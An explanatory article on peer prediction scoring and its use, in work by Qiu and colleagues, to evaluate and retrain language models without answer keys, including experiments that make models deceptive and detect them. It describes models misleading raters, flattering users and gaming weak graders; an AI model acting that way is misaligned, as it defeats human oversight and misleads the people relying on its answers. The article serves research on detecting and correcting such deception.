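# Peer prediction for evaluating and training truthful language models

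## How an answer is scored without an answer key

Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that reward a report based on its statistical relation to reports from other people or models, without using a known correct answer. Economists and computer scientists developed it for product ratings, peer review and surveys, where someone wants honest opinions but cannot check them. In the last few years, researchers have applied it to large language models because the people who train and test these models increasingly face the same problem.

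Developers shape and compare language models largely by grading their answers. The grader is either a person or, more cheaply, a second language model that marks each answer directly, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Either kind of grader must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. A model that is stronger than its grader can get high marks for answers that only look right. An answer key would solve this problem, but keys for hard questions are scarce because somebody has to solve the questions first. If a model outperforms humans at most reasoning tasks, there may be nobody who can solve the questions needed to test it.

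In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) cite several documented cases in which weak grading failed. Some models learned to mislead the people rating them, some flattered users' opinions, and some raised their marks from a weaker grading model until the marks were meaningless. The paper proposes giving the weak model an easier job than grading. The weak model predicts what a second model answered, and the first model's answer is scored by how much it improves that prediction.

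The intuition is that people who know the correct answer can predict others' mistakes better than people who are mistaken can predict the correct answer. In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people divide the radii and say 3. The correct answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn of its own (the setters of the 1982 SAT, the American college admission test, got this wrong). Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can easily guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. An outsider who knows no geometry could notice this asymmetry by comparing predictions with answers.

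### From product ratings to language models

The simplest way to score an answer that nobody can check is to reward agreement with other answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 such schemes, traces this one to a 2004 computer game in which two players label the same image and score points when their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", since the partner probably doesn't know the species. Rewarding agreement therefore leads people to guess what most others will say.

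In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) named peer prediction and developed its first working form, with buyers' ratings in mind. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 85% of buyers have a pleasant experience with a good product and 45% with a bad one. A buyer who has an unpleasant experience will suspect that the product is bad, but she will still put the chance that the next buyer will be pleased at 54%. If the website pays her for agreeing with the next buyer, she will falsely report that she was pleased.

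Miller and colleagues instead convert her report into a forecast of another buyer's report, and score the forecast. "Unpleasant" becomes a forecast that the other buyer is pleased with probability 54%, and "pleasant" becomes a forecast of 71%. The forecast can be scored with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. The score is zero if she gave that outcome a probability of 100%, and it falls steeply as the probability nears zero. A forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating exactly the probability she believes. The disappointed buyer believes 54%, so her expected score is −0.69 if she honestly reports "unpleasant" and −0.75 if she falsely reports "pleasant".

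Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, no buyer expects to gain by changing her strategy. This is called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when agents hold private information and reason about it in probabilities. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting by everyone is such an equilibrium.

The scheme is hard to use in practice because the website must know the 50%, 85% and 45% to turn reports into forecasts. These numbers make up the prior, the probabilities that the agents hold before anyone has seen any evidence, and in most real settings nobody can supply them. An earlier paper, *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), uses the respondents' own predictions instead of a known prior. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and answers that turn out more common than the group predicted receive high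 scores. The method's guarantee, however, assumes an unlimited number of respondents.

A more serious problem is that honesty may be only one of several equilibria, and another may score higher. In the example above, suppose every buyer always reports a pleasant experience. The website then scores each buyer on a 71% forecast that always comes true, which gives ln 0.71 = −0.34, whereas honest buyers average −0.63. No buyer can score higher by reporting differently, yet the ratings carry no information about the product. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) call uninformative equilibria a long-standing concern in the field. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. A flat fee produced more honest reports than the mechanism did, though in that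 game honesty took no effort and coordination was unusually easy.

*Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) addresses both weaknesses by giving three people different roles. A target gives an answer. An expert forecasts that answer, then hears a source's answer and forecasts again. The source's pay rises with the improvement from the first forecast to the second. The mechanism no longer needs the prior, because the expert makes the forecasts. It also stops rewarding empty answers. If everyone always says "pleasant", the expert can predict the target's answer perfectly without the source, so the source can't improve the forecast. Schoenebeck and Yu proved that total pay is higher under honesty than under any other equilibrium, except those in which people relabel their answers, saying yes for no and no for yes throughout.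 Total pay in those equilibria is the same as under honesty.

All of these schemes score people, mostly on answers short enough to tabulate. Language models made it easier to score longer answers because they can assign a probability to any text. Lu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used one in their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) to estimate how well one written peer review predicts another, so that a conference or website could reward informative reviewers. GEM, which Xu, Lu, Schoenebeck and Kong published at ICLR 2025, applies a similar estimate to reviews written by language models and measures how much information each review shares with a reference that need not be a gold standard. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (NeurIPS 2025) has several models assess another model's output and scores the assessors by how much information their verdicts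 share, without training any of the models further.

### The scoring algorithm

Qiu and colleagues extend the three roles to any number of models. The participants are the models that receive scores, and the experts are the models that make the predictions. The experts may be much weaker than the participants. The inputs are a question, one answer from each participant, and the experts.

In each round the algorithm picks one participant as the source, another as the target, and one expert. The expert first puts a probability on the target's answer given the question alone. It then sees the source's answer and puts a new probability on the same target answer. The source earns the difference of the logarithms:

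log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

The result is positive if the source's answer raised the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer, negative if it lowered that probability, and zero if it left it unchanged. The algorithm repeats this for every pair of participants, in both directions, with every expert. A participant's final score is its average over the rounds in which it was the source. As printed, the loop also pairs each participant with itself, but the proof and a second version of the algorithm leave those rounds out. Without them, four participants and one expert make 12 rounds. The scores rank the answers or models in one group against each other and have no fixed pass mark.

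The target receives no reward in its round, but participants don't know which role they are playing, so each answer has to serve for both. The expert's reward is the sum of its two log-probabilities, which is the logarithmic score applied twice. An expert that believes the target will say yes with probability 0.8 expects a score of −0.50 if it reports 0.8, −0.64 if it exaggerates to 0.95, and −0.69 if it reports 0.5. This reward is meant to keep experts honest if they are trained too. Qiu and colleagues did not need it in their experiments because their experts were fixed models.

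Each participant only answers the question, and a third party, the expert, turns that answer into a prediction. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues explain why they rejected having participants predict each other. If a participant earned points for predicting others and for being hard to predict, it could make its predictions in earnest and then answer the actual question at random. Combining answering and predicting into one task prevents this.

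Qiu and colleagues also changed how the reward is calculated. They subtract the score of the first forecast once, whereas Schoenebeck and Yu subtract it three times, which makes the total reward highest under honesty. Subtracting it once gives a steadier measure and keeps honesty as an equilibrium, but loses the guarantee about the total reward.

When everyone reports honestly and the expert's probabilities are right, a source's average score is the mutual information between the two answers, which is the average amount by which knowing one answer improves the prediction of the other. A standard theorem holds that no reworking of an answer, whether by distorting it or by leaving things out, can raise its mutual information with something else. The guarantee that honesty is rewarded rests on this theorem. But because the score measures only mutual information, a participant gains nothing by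 reporting something that bears on nobody else's answer. Qiu and colleagues raise this problem in the slides. They propose a large and varied group, in which no participant can be sure that it alone holds a piece of information, and describe this as more of a heuristic than a solution.

### A yes-or-no question by hand

Suppose two participants, the source and the target, answer a yes-or-no question. Both privately think the answer is yes with probability 0.4, both think it is no with probability 0.4, and each of the two possible mismatches has probability 0.1. The expert knows these probabilities, so before it sees the source's answer, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the target's possible answers. After seeing the source answer yes, it raises the probability of yes to 0.8 and lowers that of no to 0.2.

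If the target did say yes, the source earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the target said no, the source earns ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. A mismatch costs about twice what an agreement brings in, so the source needs to agree with the target roughly two times in three just to break even. How often it does so depends on its strategy, given an honest target and an expert that takes the source at its word:

| Source's strategy | Chance of agreement | Expected score |
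|---|---|---|
| Reports what it privately holds | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Always reports the opposite | 0.2 | −0.64 |
| Always says yes | 0.5 | −0.22 |

The honest source's score of 0.19 is the mutual information between the two answers, measured with natural logarithms. The source that always says yes loses because the expert treats each yes as evidence when it is none. If the expert knew about the habit, it would ignore the answer and the source would score zero, which is still less than 0.19. If the expert knew that a source always reports the opposite, it would flip the answer back and predict as well as it does with honest answers, so the source would score the full 0.19. Schoenebeck and Yu had to exempt this relabelling from their theorem. The score measures how much information an answer gives someone who knows how to interpret it, and a consistent liar's answers give as much as an honest participant's.

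With even odds, as here, the rule looks like a reward for agreement, but with uneven odds the two differ. Suppose the probability that both hold "yes" is 0.84, that both hold "no" is 0.04, and that each mismatch occurs is 0.06. A source that privately holds "no" should expect the target to say "yes" with probability 0.6, so a simple reward for agreement would lead it to say "yes" too. Under peer prediction, an honest "no" scores 0.31 on average and a false "yes" scores −0.14. The expert had given the target's "no" a probability of only 0.1 beforehand, so a source whose answer raises it to 0.4 has supplied a lot of information when the target does say "no". A minority answer can therefore score well if it makes other people's answers easier to predict.

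### Scoring written answers

Developers are usually interested in answers longer than a yes or no. Qiu and colleagues score the participant's whole written response, including the reasoning. They say typical responses run from 300 to 1,000 words, although their stated limit of 512 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes) would cut most English answers off at around 400 words. A language model can calculate the probability of an answer this long without listing every possible alternative, which would be impossible. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of that probability is the sum of their logarithms.

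The expert's prompt describes two students, Alice (the source) and Bob (the target), who answer questions without seeing each other's work. It lists three earlier questions, picked at random, with both students' answers to each. It then gives the current question with Alice's answer and a request for Bob's. The program supplies the exact text that the target produced and records the log-probability that the expert assigns to it, so the expert doesn't generate any text.

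A second prompt leaves out Alice's answers. It contains three earlier questions with Bob's answers, followed by the new question, and the program again computes the log-probability of Bob's actual answer. The source's reward for that round is the first log-probability minus the second.

The earlier questions show the expert how long Bob's answers run, how he lays out an argument, and how often he seems to go wrong. Both prompts contain that record, so much of what is predictable about Bob's style should cancel in the subtraction. Only the first prompt shows how Alice's answers have related to his. In principle, an expert could learn from it that Alice's claims tend to be the reverse of Bob's and read her next answer accordingly, as in the relabelling case above, but three examples give it little to learn this from, especially if it is a small model.

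Scoring the full text also makes the reasoning dominate the score, as Qiu and colleagues note, because it makes up nearly all of the tokens. The final letter or figure hardly counts. An answer that reaches the right result through muddled reasoning may do little to help the expert predict a clear derivation. But an answer can also help by using the same phrases as the target answer, and the formula doesn't distinguish this from help with the substance. The worked example didn't have this ambiguity because a yes has only one wording.

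Qiu and colleagues compare their method with majority voting, the more familiar way to combine several unreliable answers. Voting requires counting matching answers, which works for multiple choice but not for a page of argument. With two participants, any disagreement is a tie. Peer prediction usually still gives the two different scores, because they swap roles as source and target, and one answer may help predict the other more than the reverse.

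## What the theorems prove about a single deceptive model

In the yes-or-no example, a source lost by lying to an expert that believed it. Qiu and colleagues prove that no model gains by being the only one to lie, for any set of possible answers and any number of models, as long as all the models share the same beliefs about one another. They then try to drop the assumption of shared beliefs, which requires a very large group of models.

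### One liar among honest models

Theorem 1 assumes that each participant has a personal answer, which is what it privately believes the answer to be. Participants see only their own personal answers, but all participants and experts share a common prior, meaning they agree on how probable each combination of personal answers is. An honest participant reports its personal answer, while a deceptive one follows some other rule, such as swapping yes and no or always saying yes. According to the theorem, if each model's payoff is its score, honest reporting by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

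The experts are the easy part of the proof, because the logarithmic score already gives them a reason to be honest.

For participants, the proof compares what a source earns by honesty with what it earns by lying while everyone else stays honest. The source has no influence on the expert's first forecast, so that part of the score cancels. The cost of lying is the average value of

log [ Pr(target's answer | source's personal answer) / Pr(target's answer | source's false report) ]

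For any given personal answer, this average is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much a forecaster loses by using one set of probabilities when another is right. The right forecast here is the one that follows from the source's personal answer, and the false report leads the expert to a different one. Since wrong probabilities never beat the right ones on average, the divergence is never negative, and a lone liar can't gain. (At this step the printed proof conditions on all the other participants' answers, although the expert sees only the source's. The argument works with the source's answer alone.)

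When the source that always reports the opposite believes the answer is "yes", the right forecast for the target is 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no, but its false "no" leads the expert to forecast 0.2 for yes and 0.8 for no. The divergence between the right forecast and the expert's is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83, which is the gap between the honest source's score of 0.19 and the liar's score of −0.64.

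If the true and false answers lead the expert to the same forecast, the divergence is zero and lying carries no penalty. Schoenebeck and Yu, whose mechanism Qiu and colleagues adapted, exclude this case by assuming stochastic relevance, which means that any two different answers from the source lead to different forecasts in at least some circumstances. With this assumption, they prove that a lone liar is always penalized. Qiu and colleagues don't make the assumption, so they prove only that the liar doesn't gain. A better scoring rule wouldn't help because, as Schoenebeck and Yu (2020) point out in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, some form of stochastic relevance is necessary for honesty to be strictly the best choice.

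For the same reason, a model scores nothing for information that no peer shares. Suppose several models judge whether a long mathematical proof is sound, and one of them finds a gap that none of the others would notice. If the gap has no bearing on the others' answers, the expert forecasts those answers the same way whether the model says "sound" or "flawed", and the model scores zero either way. Qiu and colleagues write that their mechanism penalises answers that leave out information, but their proof supports this only for information that helps predict another model's answer. They suggest a larger group as a remedy, which works only if some other member knows something related. That is least likely for a model far ahead of all its peers, which is also the model that developers most need help checking.

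### Why no other equilibrium pays participants more

Theorem 1 also covers the dishonest equilibria that were a problem for earlier mechanisms. When everyone is honest, a participant's expected score is the mutual information between its personal answer and another participant's, averaged over the others. In any other equilibrium, participants process their personal answers by some rule before reporting them. The experts know these rules, because in equilibrium their forecasts must be the best available, and they interpret the reports accordingly. Each score is then the mutual information between two processed answers. Processing the source's or the target's answer can't raise the mutual information, so no equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score than honesty does.

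In the yes-or-no example, empty answers earn less than honesty, but swapping "yes" and "no" earns the same as honesty, and no scoring rule of this kind can break the tie. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) sets out the general case for paying people by mutual information and also proves this limit. The proof compares a world in which most participants privately hold "yes" with a mirror-image world in which most hold "no". Honest reports in the first world look exactly like swapped reports in the second, and vice versa, so a mechanism designed without knowledge of the prior has to pay them the same. If honesty paid more than swapping in both worlds, honest participants in the first world would have to earn both more and less than honest participants in the second. Kong and Schoenebeck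 consider this a minor concern for people, because swapping is unnatural, risky and as much work as telling the truth.

A more practical weakness is that the experts' forecasts must account for the rules the participants actually follow. Kong and Schoenebeck identify the same problem in the original mechanism of Miller and colleagues, which turns reports into forecasts as if everyone were honest. In the uneven yes-or-no example, the expert gives the target's "no" a probability of 0.1, and raises it to 0.4 if the source says "no". If every participant always says "no" and the expert's forecasts stay the same, each source scores ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 per round, while honest participants average 0.04. An expert that learned from experience would soon predict "no" with certainty, and the sources' scores would fall to zero. But the experts in the experiments were fixed models that saw three earlier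 questions, and Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee that such an expert would adjust its forecasts.

Qiu and colleagues word the theorem as if honesty gave every agent, including experts, the highest score. Their proof covers only participants, and the claim is false for experts. With honest participants in the even yes-or-no example, an expert's expected score is −0.69 for its first forecast and −0.50 for its second, for a total of −1.19. If all participants always say "yes", the expert predicts them perfectly and scores zero, the highest possible score.

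Schoenebeck and Yu's triple subtraction avoided this problem. Under it, the payments to source and expert total twice the mutual information, which is 0.39 per round under honesty and zero under empty answers. Under Qiu and colleagues' single subtraction, the total is −1.00 under honesty and zero under empty answers. But the single subtraction reduces noise, because the first forecast's score depends on how surprising the target's answer was, not on the quality of the source's answer.

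The change does little harm while participants and experts are separate groups, because participants still earn the most under honesty and experts can't make them give empty answers. It would matter if the same models took turns in all three roles, which Qiu and colleagues raise as a possibility in their slides. Each model would then have an incentive to maximize the total, and all of them would do better by always saying "yes".

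### Honest answers and correct answers

The proof never refers to the correct answer. If a participant believes the small circle turns 3 times, it is honest in the theorem's sense when it answers 3 and deceptive when it answers 4, even though 4 is correct. This suits the field's original uses, such as collecting buyers' opinions of a product, where there is no correct answer. For language models, it means that pressure towards honesty improves accuracy only where a model would otherwise give a worse answer than the one it believes. If all the models believe the same wrong answer and report it, they are all honest, and the theorem gives them no incentive to change.

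The theorem also does not establish that the better-informed of two models scores higher. Unlike the circle puzzle, mutual information is symmetric, so one answer carries exactly as much information about a second as the second carries about the first. With only two participants, the expert and the novice earn the same score if the expert's probabilities are right. A well-informed participant can score higher than the others in a larger group, where its answers may be related to more of the others' answers.

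### When models disagree about the probabilities

Models trained on different data won't all assign the same probabilities to one another's answers. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption that they do, known as a common prior, the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, and they try to remove it with Theorem 2. They proved Theorem 1 by extending Schoenebeck and Yu's argument from three agents to many, but Theorem 2 is new.

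Each participant and each expert now has its own prior, drawn at random from the same population. A lie might work on one expert because of that expert's odd beliefs, but it is unlikely to work on a large, representative panel. The proof resembles statistical proofs of how well a sample represents its population.

The result needs two limits on how extreme the priors can be:

- I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's. Under any prior in the population, learning one answer may multiply or divide the probability of another by at most e to the power I₀.
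- L₀ limits disagreement between priors. The probabilities that two agents give to the same answer from the same participant may differ by a factor of at most e to the power L₀.

If there are m experts, n participants and |A| possible answers, the theorem requires that

m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Honest reporting is then an ε-Bayesian Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ, so an agent may still gain by lying, but by no more than ε. This holds even if the agents disagree about the population of priors.

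The theorem applies to a modified scoring rule, Algorithm 2, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose one expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Algorithm 2 averages these to 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. The original algorithm averages the two logarithms, which gives −1.20. Averaging the probabilities first keeps a single expert's near-zero probability from dominating the result. Qiu and colleagues regard the difference as minor and expect the original algorithm to be good enough in practice.

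To see what size of group the formula demands, take a question with four options, and suppose that no agent ever gives any option less than 1%, either before or after seeing another participant's answer. (Qiu and colleagues offer a 1% floor as one realistic way to satisfy their assumption.) No option can then have more than 97%, so probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 97, and I₀ and L₀ are each at most ln 97 = 4.57. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the requirement is

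(16 × 9.15/0.1) × ln(9.15/0.1 + 4/0.05) ≈ 7,500

That means about 7,500 experts and 7,500 participants, and scoring one question would take more than 400 billion rounds. Even then, the permitted gain of 0.1 is over half of what the honest source earned in the yes-or-no example. Lowering it to 0.01 would require about 100,000 experts and 100,000 participants.

The formula requires even larger groups for written answers. Qiu and colleagues give all strings of fewer than 1,024 characters as an example of an answer space. With that many possible answers, the required group size exceeds seven million even if I₀ and L₀ stay at 4.57, and they would surely be larger for long texts. The experiments often use one expert and two to four participants. Much smaller groups than the formula requires may work well, since it gives a sufficient size, but Theorem 2 offers no reason to expect this.

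The exact figures also deserve some caution. The theorem's condition as printed has a term that grows with 1/ε, but the appendix refers to that term as growing with 1/ε². The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from the true average and normally requires a number of samples that grows with 1/ε². With the appendix's term, the four-option example needs about 45,000 experts. The proof also treats the experts' average probability as if it approached the geometric mean of the priors, but these are different quantities however many experts there are.

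Theorem 2 is weaker than Theorem 1 in other ways. It shows that honesty is nearly an equilibrium, but not that honesty yields at least as high a reward as every other equilibrium. Its guarantee is also *ex ante*, which in the proof means that it holds on average over the priors a participant might have had. A participant whose beliefs are already fixed and unusual can still gain by lying.

Suppose nine agents in ten hold the beliefs of the even yes-or-no example, and the tenth holds those of the uneven one, in which "yes" is far more common. A participant with the minority beliefs whose private answer is "no" expects another participant to say "yes" with probability 0.6. The experts' average probability of "yes" rises from 0.54 to 0.81 if the source says "yes" and falls to 0.24 if the source says "no". The participant therefore expects to score −0.29 with an honest "no" and −0.12 with a false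 "yes". Adding more experts or participants doesn't change this. Peer prediction was invented to remove the pressure on people with minority opinions to misreport them, but the pressure remains when those people also disagree with the experts about how common their opinion is. A trained language model is in this position because its beliefs are fixed before anyone scores it.

### Why the theorems don't rank untrained models

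An equilibrium describes what a model would gain or lose by answering differently. This affects the model's behaviour only if something pushes it towards higher scores. Qiu and colleagues name two such pressures. Developers can train the model on its scores, or the model can work out how to score well while answering. They acknowledge that the theory alone suggests the method would work only on models trained with its reward, so they use experiments to test whether it also works on others.

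A model may not reach the equilibrium even with training. Feng, Yu and Chen note in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that the usual results assume Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and agents that learn by trial and error may not update this way. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* proves that assessors who adjust their reports from round to round have sublinear regret, meaning that their average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

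Experience with people is another reason for caution. Lehmann found that many mechanisms have been proved to make honesty an equilibrium, but that evidence that they make people more truthful is sparse and weak. He mainly blames the mechanisms' complexity, since an incentive has no effect on people who can't tell how their answers affect their rewards. Training a model avoids this problem because it favours higher-scoring answers whether or not the model could explain the scoring rule. But a model that is only evaluated, and not trained on the score or told about it, is more like people who don't understand how they are rewarded.

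The divergence argument does show that an untrained liar can't raise its score by lying, whatever its reasons, if its peers are honest and the experts' probabilities are right. But this compares the liar's score with what it would get by being honest, and an evaluator wants to compare it with other models. Suppose a source agrees with the target 80% of the time when honest, but lies on one question in ten. Its lies lower its score from 0.19 to 0.11. An honest source that knows less and agrees with the target only 60% of the time scores 0.02, so the occasional liar ranks higher, which is consistent with the theorems.

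With two participants, the ideal expert can't separate a liar from an honest model. The consistent liar in the yes-or-no example scores −0.64 as the source. When they swap roles, the honest model must help the expert predict the liar's reversed answers, and it also scores −0.64. An actual language model acting as the expert usually gives the two participants different scores, because its forecasts in the two directions needn't fit together as the laws of probability require. The theorem therefore doesn't explain any success with two participants.

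Adding honest participants breaks the tie. If one of four participants always reports the opposite, and each pair is otherwise related as in the example, the liar still averages −0.64. Each honest model loses 0.64 in its round with the liar but earns 0.19 in each of its two rounds with the other honest models, so it averages −0.08.

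## Experiments on retraining and detecting deceptive models

The theorems leave open whether the scores are useful when one weak expert scores a handful of ordinary models. Qiu and colleagues tested this by using the scores to retrain a model they had first made deceptive, and by checking whether they could use the scores to tell honest models from deceptive ones without retraining.

The main experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and common knowledge. The questions came from public tests such as MATH and MMLU. The scoring did not use the tests' answer keys, which served only to measure accuracy afterwards. Multiple-choice questions were reworded so that models had to write out an answer.

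### Retraining a deceptive model

The model to be retrained was Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a language model. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 machine-written deceptive answers, and its accuracy fell from 50.8% to as low as 34.2%, depending on how long they trained it.

They then tried to restore its accuracy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, DPO adjusts the model to reduce

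−log σ( β [ log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ] )

π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The expression shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was and the rejected one less likely. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so the size of the gap between their peer prediction scores has no effect.

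Qiu and colleagues ranked the answers using SmolLM-135M, an expert with 135 million parameters. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring of several participants' answers with the lowest-scoring one, which gave 120,000 pairs. For comparison, they also built pairs from the scores of an LLM judge, which was either the same 135M model or Mistral-7B, a model about 50 times as large.

| Length of deceptive training | Accuracy after it | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of retraining | Share of the loss regained |
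|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues describe this as recovering most of the drop, though the recovery was only 50% to 60%. Accuracy had almost stopped rising by step 3,200, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap. Peer prediction with the 135M expert beat both judges, including the 7B one, but it is hard to say by how much because their chart gives only one set of recovery figures, presumably those for peer prediction.

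Three of the four participants were honest copies of one model, and only the fourth was told to deceive. The preferred answer could therefore come from a model that had never been deceptive, and the retrained model could improve by imitating it. A developer who had three honest copies could skip the scoring and train on their answers. Without a comparison against that method, we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the scores. The win over the judges is more informative, because the judges ranked answers to the same questions and a far smaller model ranked them more usefully.

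Qiu and colleagues also take the result as a sign that peer prediction withstands optimization pressure, meaning it keeps working when training pushes a model hard towards high scores. But this training was offline, so all the pairs existed before it began and the expert scored none of the model's new answers during training. The model had no chance to find, over repeated rounds, answers that score well for bad reasons, which is how models have exploited weak graders in the past. It is mildly reassuring that in a follow-up check with a different expert, which had 0.5B parameters, models trained by peer prediction still scored higher than before and deceptively trained ones scored lower.

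### Ranking and detecting models without retraining them

Peer-prediction training changed ordinary models such as Llama very little. Qiu and colleagues took this to suggest that such models already give roughly the kind of answers the scores reward, and that the scores might also work for evaluating them. They first scored the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama-3.1, using Mistral-7B as the expert. The larger versions tended to score higher across the 85 domains. Average scores also rose with accuracy from domain to domain, with a correlation of 0.50, though this varied widely by subject.

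The theory doesn't predict this ranking. Because mutual information is symmetric, an ideal expert would rank the 405B and 70B models only by how much each reveals about the 8B model's answers. Either the 405B model does reveal more, or Mistral's forecasts favour it for some other reason.

The deception tests were stricter because the participants in each run were copies of one model that differed only in their prompts. One prompt asked for honest answers and the other for false but extremely convincing ones. A further step removed any caveats in which a deceptive copy revealed that its answer was false. The participants were copies of Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma2-27B, and the experts ranged from 135M to 7B parameters. The LLM judges were the same size as the experts and scored each answer from 1 to 10.

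To compare the two methods, Qiu and colleagues used logistic regression to turn each score into a probability that the answer is honest. They then measured the cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Judges did worse than that when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size, which can happen if a judge gives convincing lies higher marks than honest answers.

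Peer prediction moved in the opposite direction. Its scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones better when the expert was smaller relative to the participants, which Qiu and colleagues call inverse scaling. They report that the method works well at size gaps above 100, but only one pairing in these tests had a gap that large, the 135M expert with the 27B participants (a gap of 200). The next largest gap was 75. For the 27B participants, every method's loss stayed above 0.5, about the loss of a forecaster who always gives the truth a probability of 60%.

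Scores predicted honesty better as the number of participants rose from 2 to 16, and groups of experts tended to beat their best single member, especially when the smaller experts had more weight. To help the judges, Qiu and colleagues also showed them up to six graded examples of honest, deceptive and mistaken answers, but peer prediction still did better than the judges when the size gap was large.

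### Two less favourable tests

A developer may care more about whether an answer is correct than whether its author had a deceptive prompt. Qiu and colleagues tested this with four participants of 0.5B to 8B parameters, and compared peer prediction with LLM judges and with a method based on the consistency of answers. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the correctness of individual answers:

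| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | LLM-as-a-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction does best with small experts, but the 7B judge has the best result overall. With a 7B expert, peer prediction tends to score wrong answers above right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no label are always low, even if the score separates the two groups perfectly. That doesn't explain a negative correlation, and it can explain only part of the shortfall. If scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would be 0.80.

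In the second test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question, and Qiu and colleagues counted how often the honest copy scored higher. A coin toss would give 50%. The results ranged from 44% to 81%, depending on the pairing. These are the results when the experts and participants all came from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Expert | 0.5B participants | 1.5B participants | 3B participants | 7B participants |
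|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 67% | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| 1.5B | 69% | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| 3B | 50% | 62% | 54% | 44% |
| 7B | 75% | 81% | 75% | 74% |

For the two smallest experts, detection improves steadily as the participants get larger, as inverse scaling would suggest. But this may simply be because larger models know more, so their honest answers are more often right and differ more from deliberate falsehoods.

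Results follow a much less regular pattern when the expert's size changes. The 3B expert is close to useless, while the 7B expert does about as well as the 0.5B one. Mistral-7B, which is as large as the best Qwen expert, averaged 62% across six kinds of participant, compared with 74% for Qwen. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as its size.

Qiu and colleagues advise developers to try several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keep the best, as they did. This is sensible, but it means the method still needs some known answers. Choosing an expert this way also assumes that the one that does best on questions people can check will do best on those they can't.

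### Does the method only reward resemblance?

Honest answers resemble one another, so if most participants are honest, the expert might simply be rewarding whatever looks like the majority. Qiu and colleagues say that this would greatly reduce the method's value. Inverse scaling appeared again when they repeated the detection test with honest and deceptive versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, so that there were three of each and no family made up the majority.

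Resemblance could still explain this result, because a question usually has fewer right answers than wrong ones. If three honest models agree while three deceptive models each invent a different falsehood, the honest answers would help the expert more even without a majority. The balanced test shows that the method can work without an honest majority, but not that it detects anything beyond agreement.

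A second worry is that models that lie on instruction may be easier to catch than models that learned to deceive. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested MisleadLM, which Wen and colleagues made in 2024 using reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model towards answers that people rate highly. MisleadLM's misleading habits emerged from this training, without any instruction to deceive. Its honest counterpart was Llama2 7B, the model it was trained from. Weak experts again did better than strong ones. This is the most realistic of the detection tests, but the extra training may also have changed MisleadLM's style, and the scores could also reflect that difference.

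### Why a weaker expert might do better

Qiu and colleagues explain inverse scaling by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A juror as capable as the other two can work out most of the answer alone, so the testimony changes little. A much weaker juror has to rely on the testimony, so honest testimony helps a great deal and false testimony does a lot of harm, which widens the gap between their scores.

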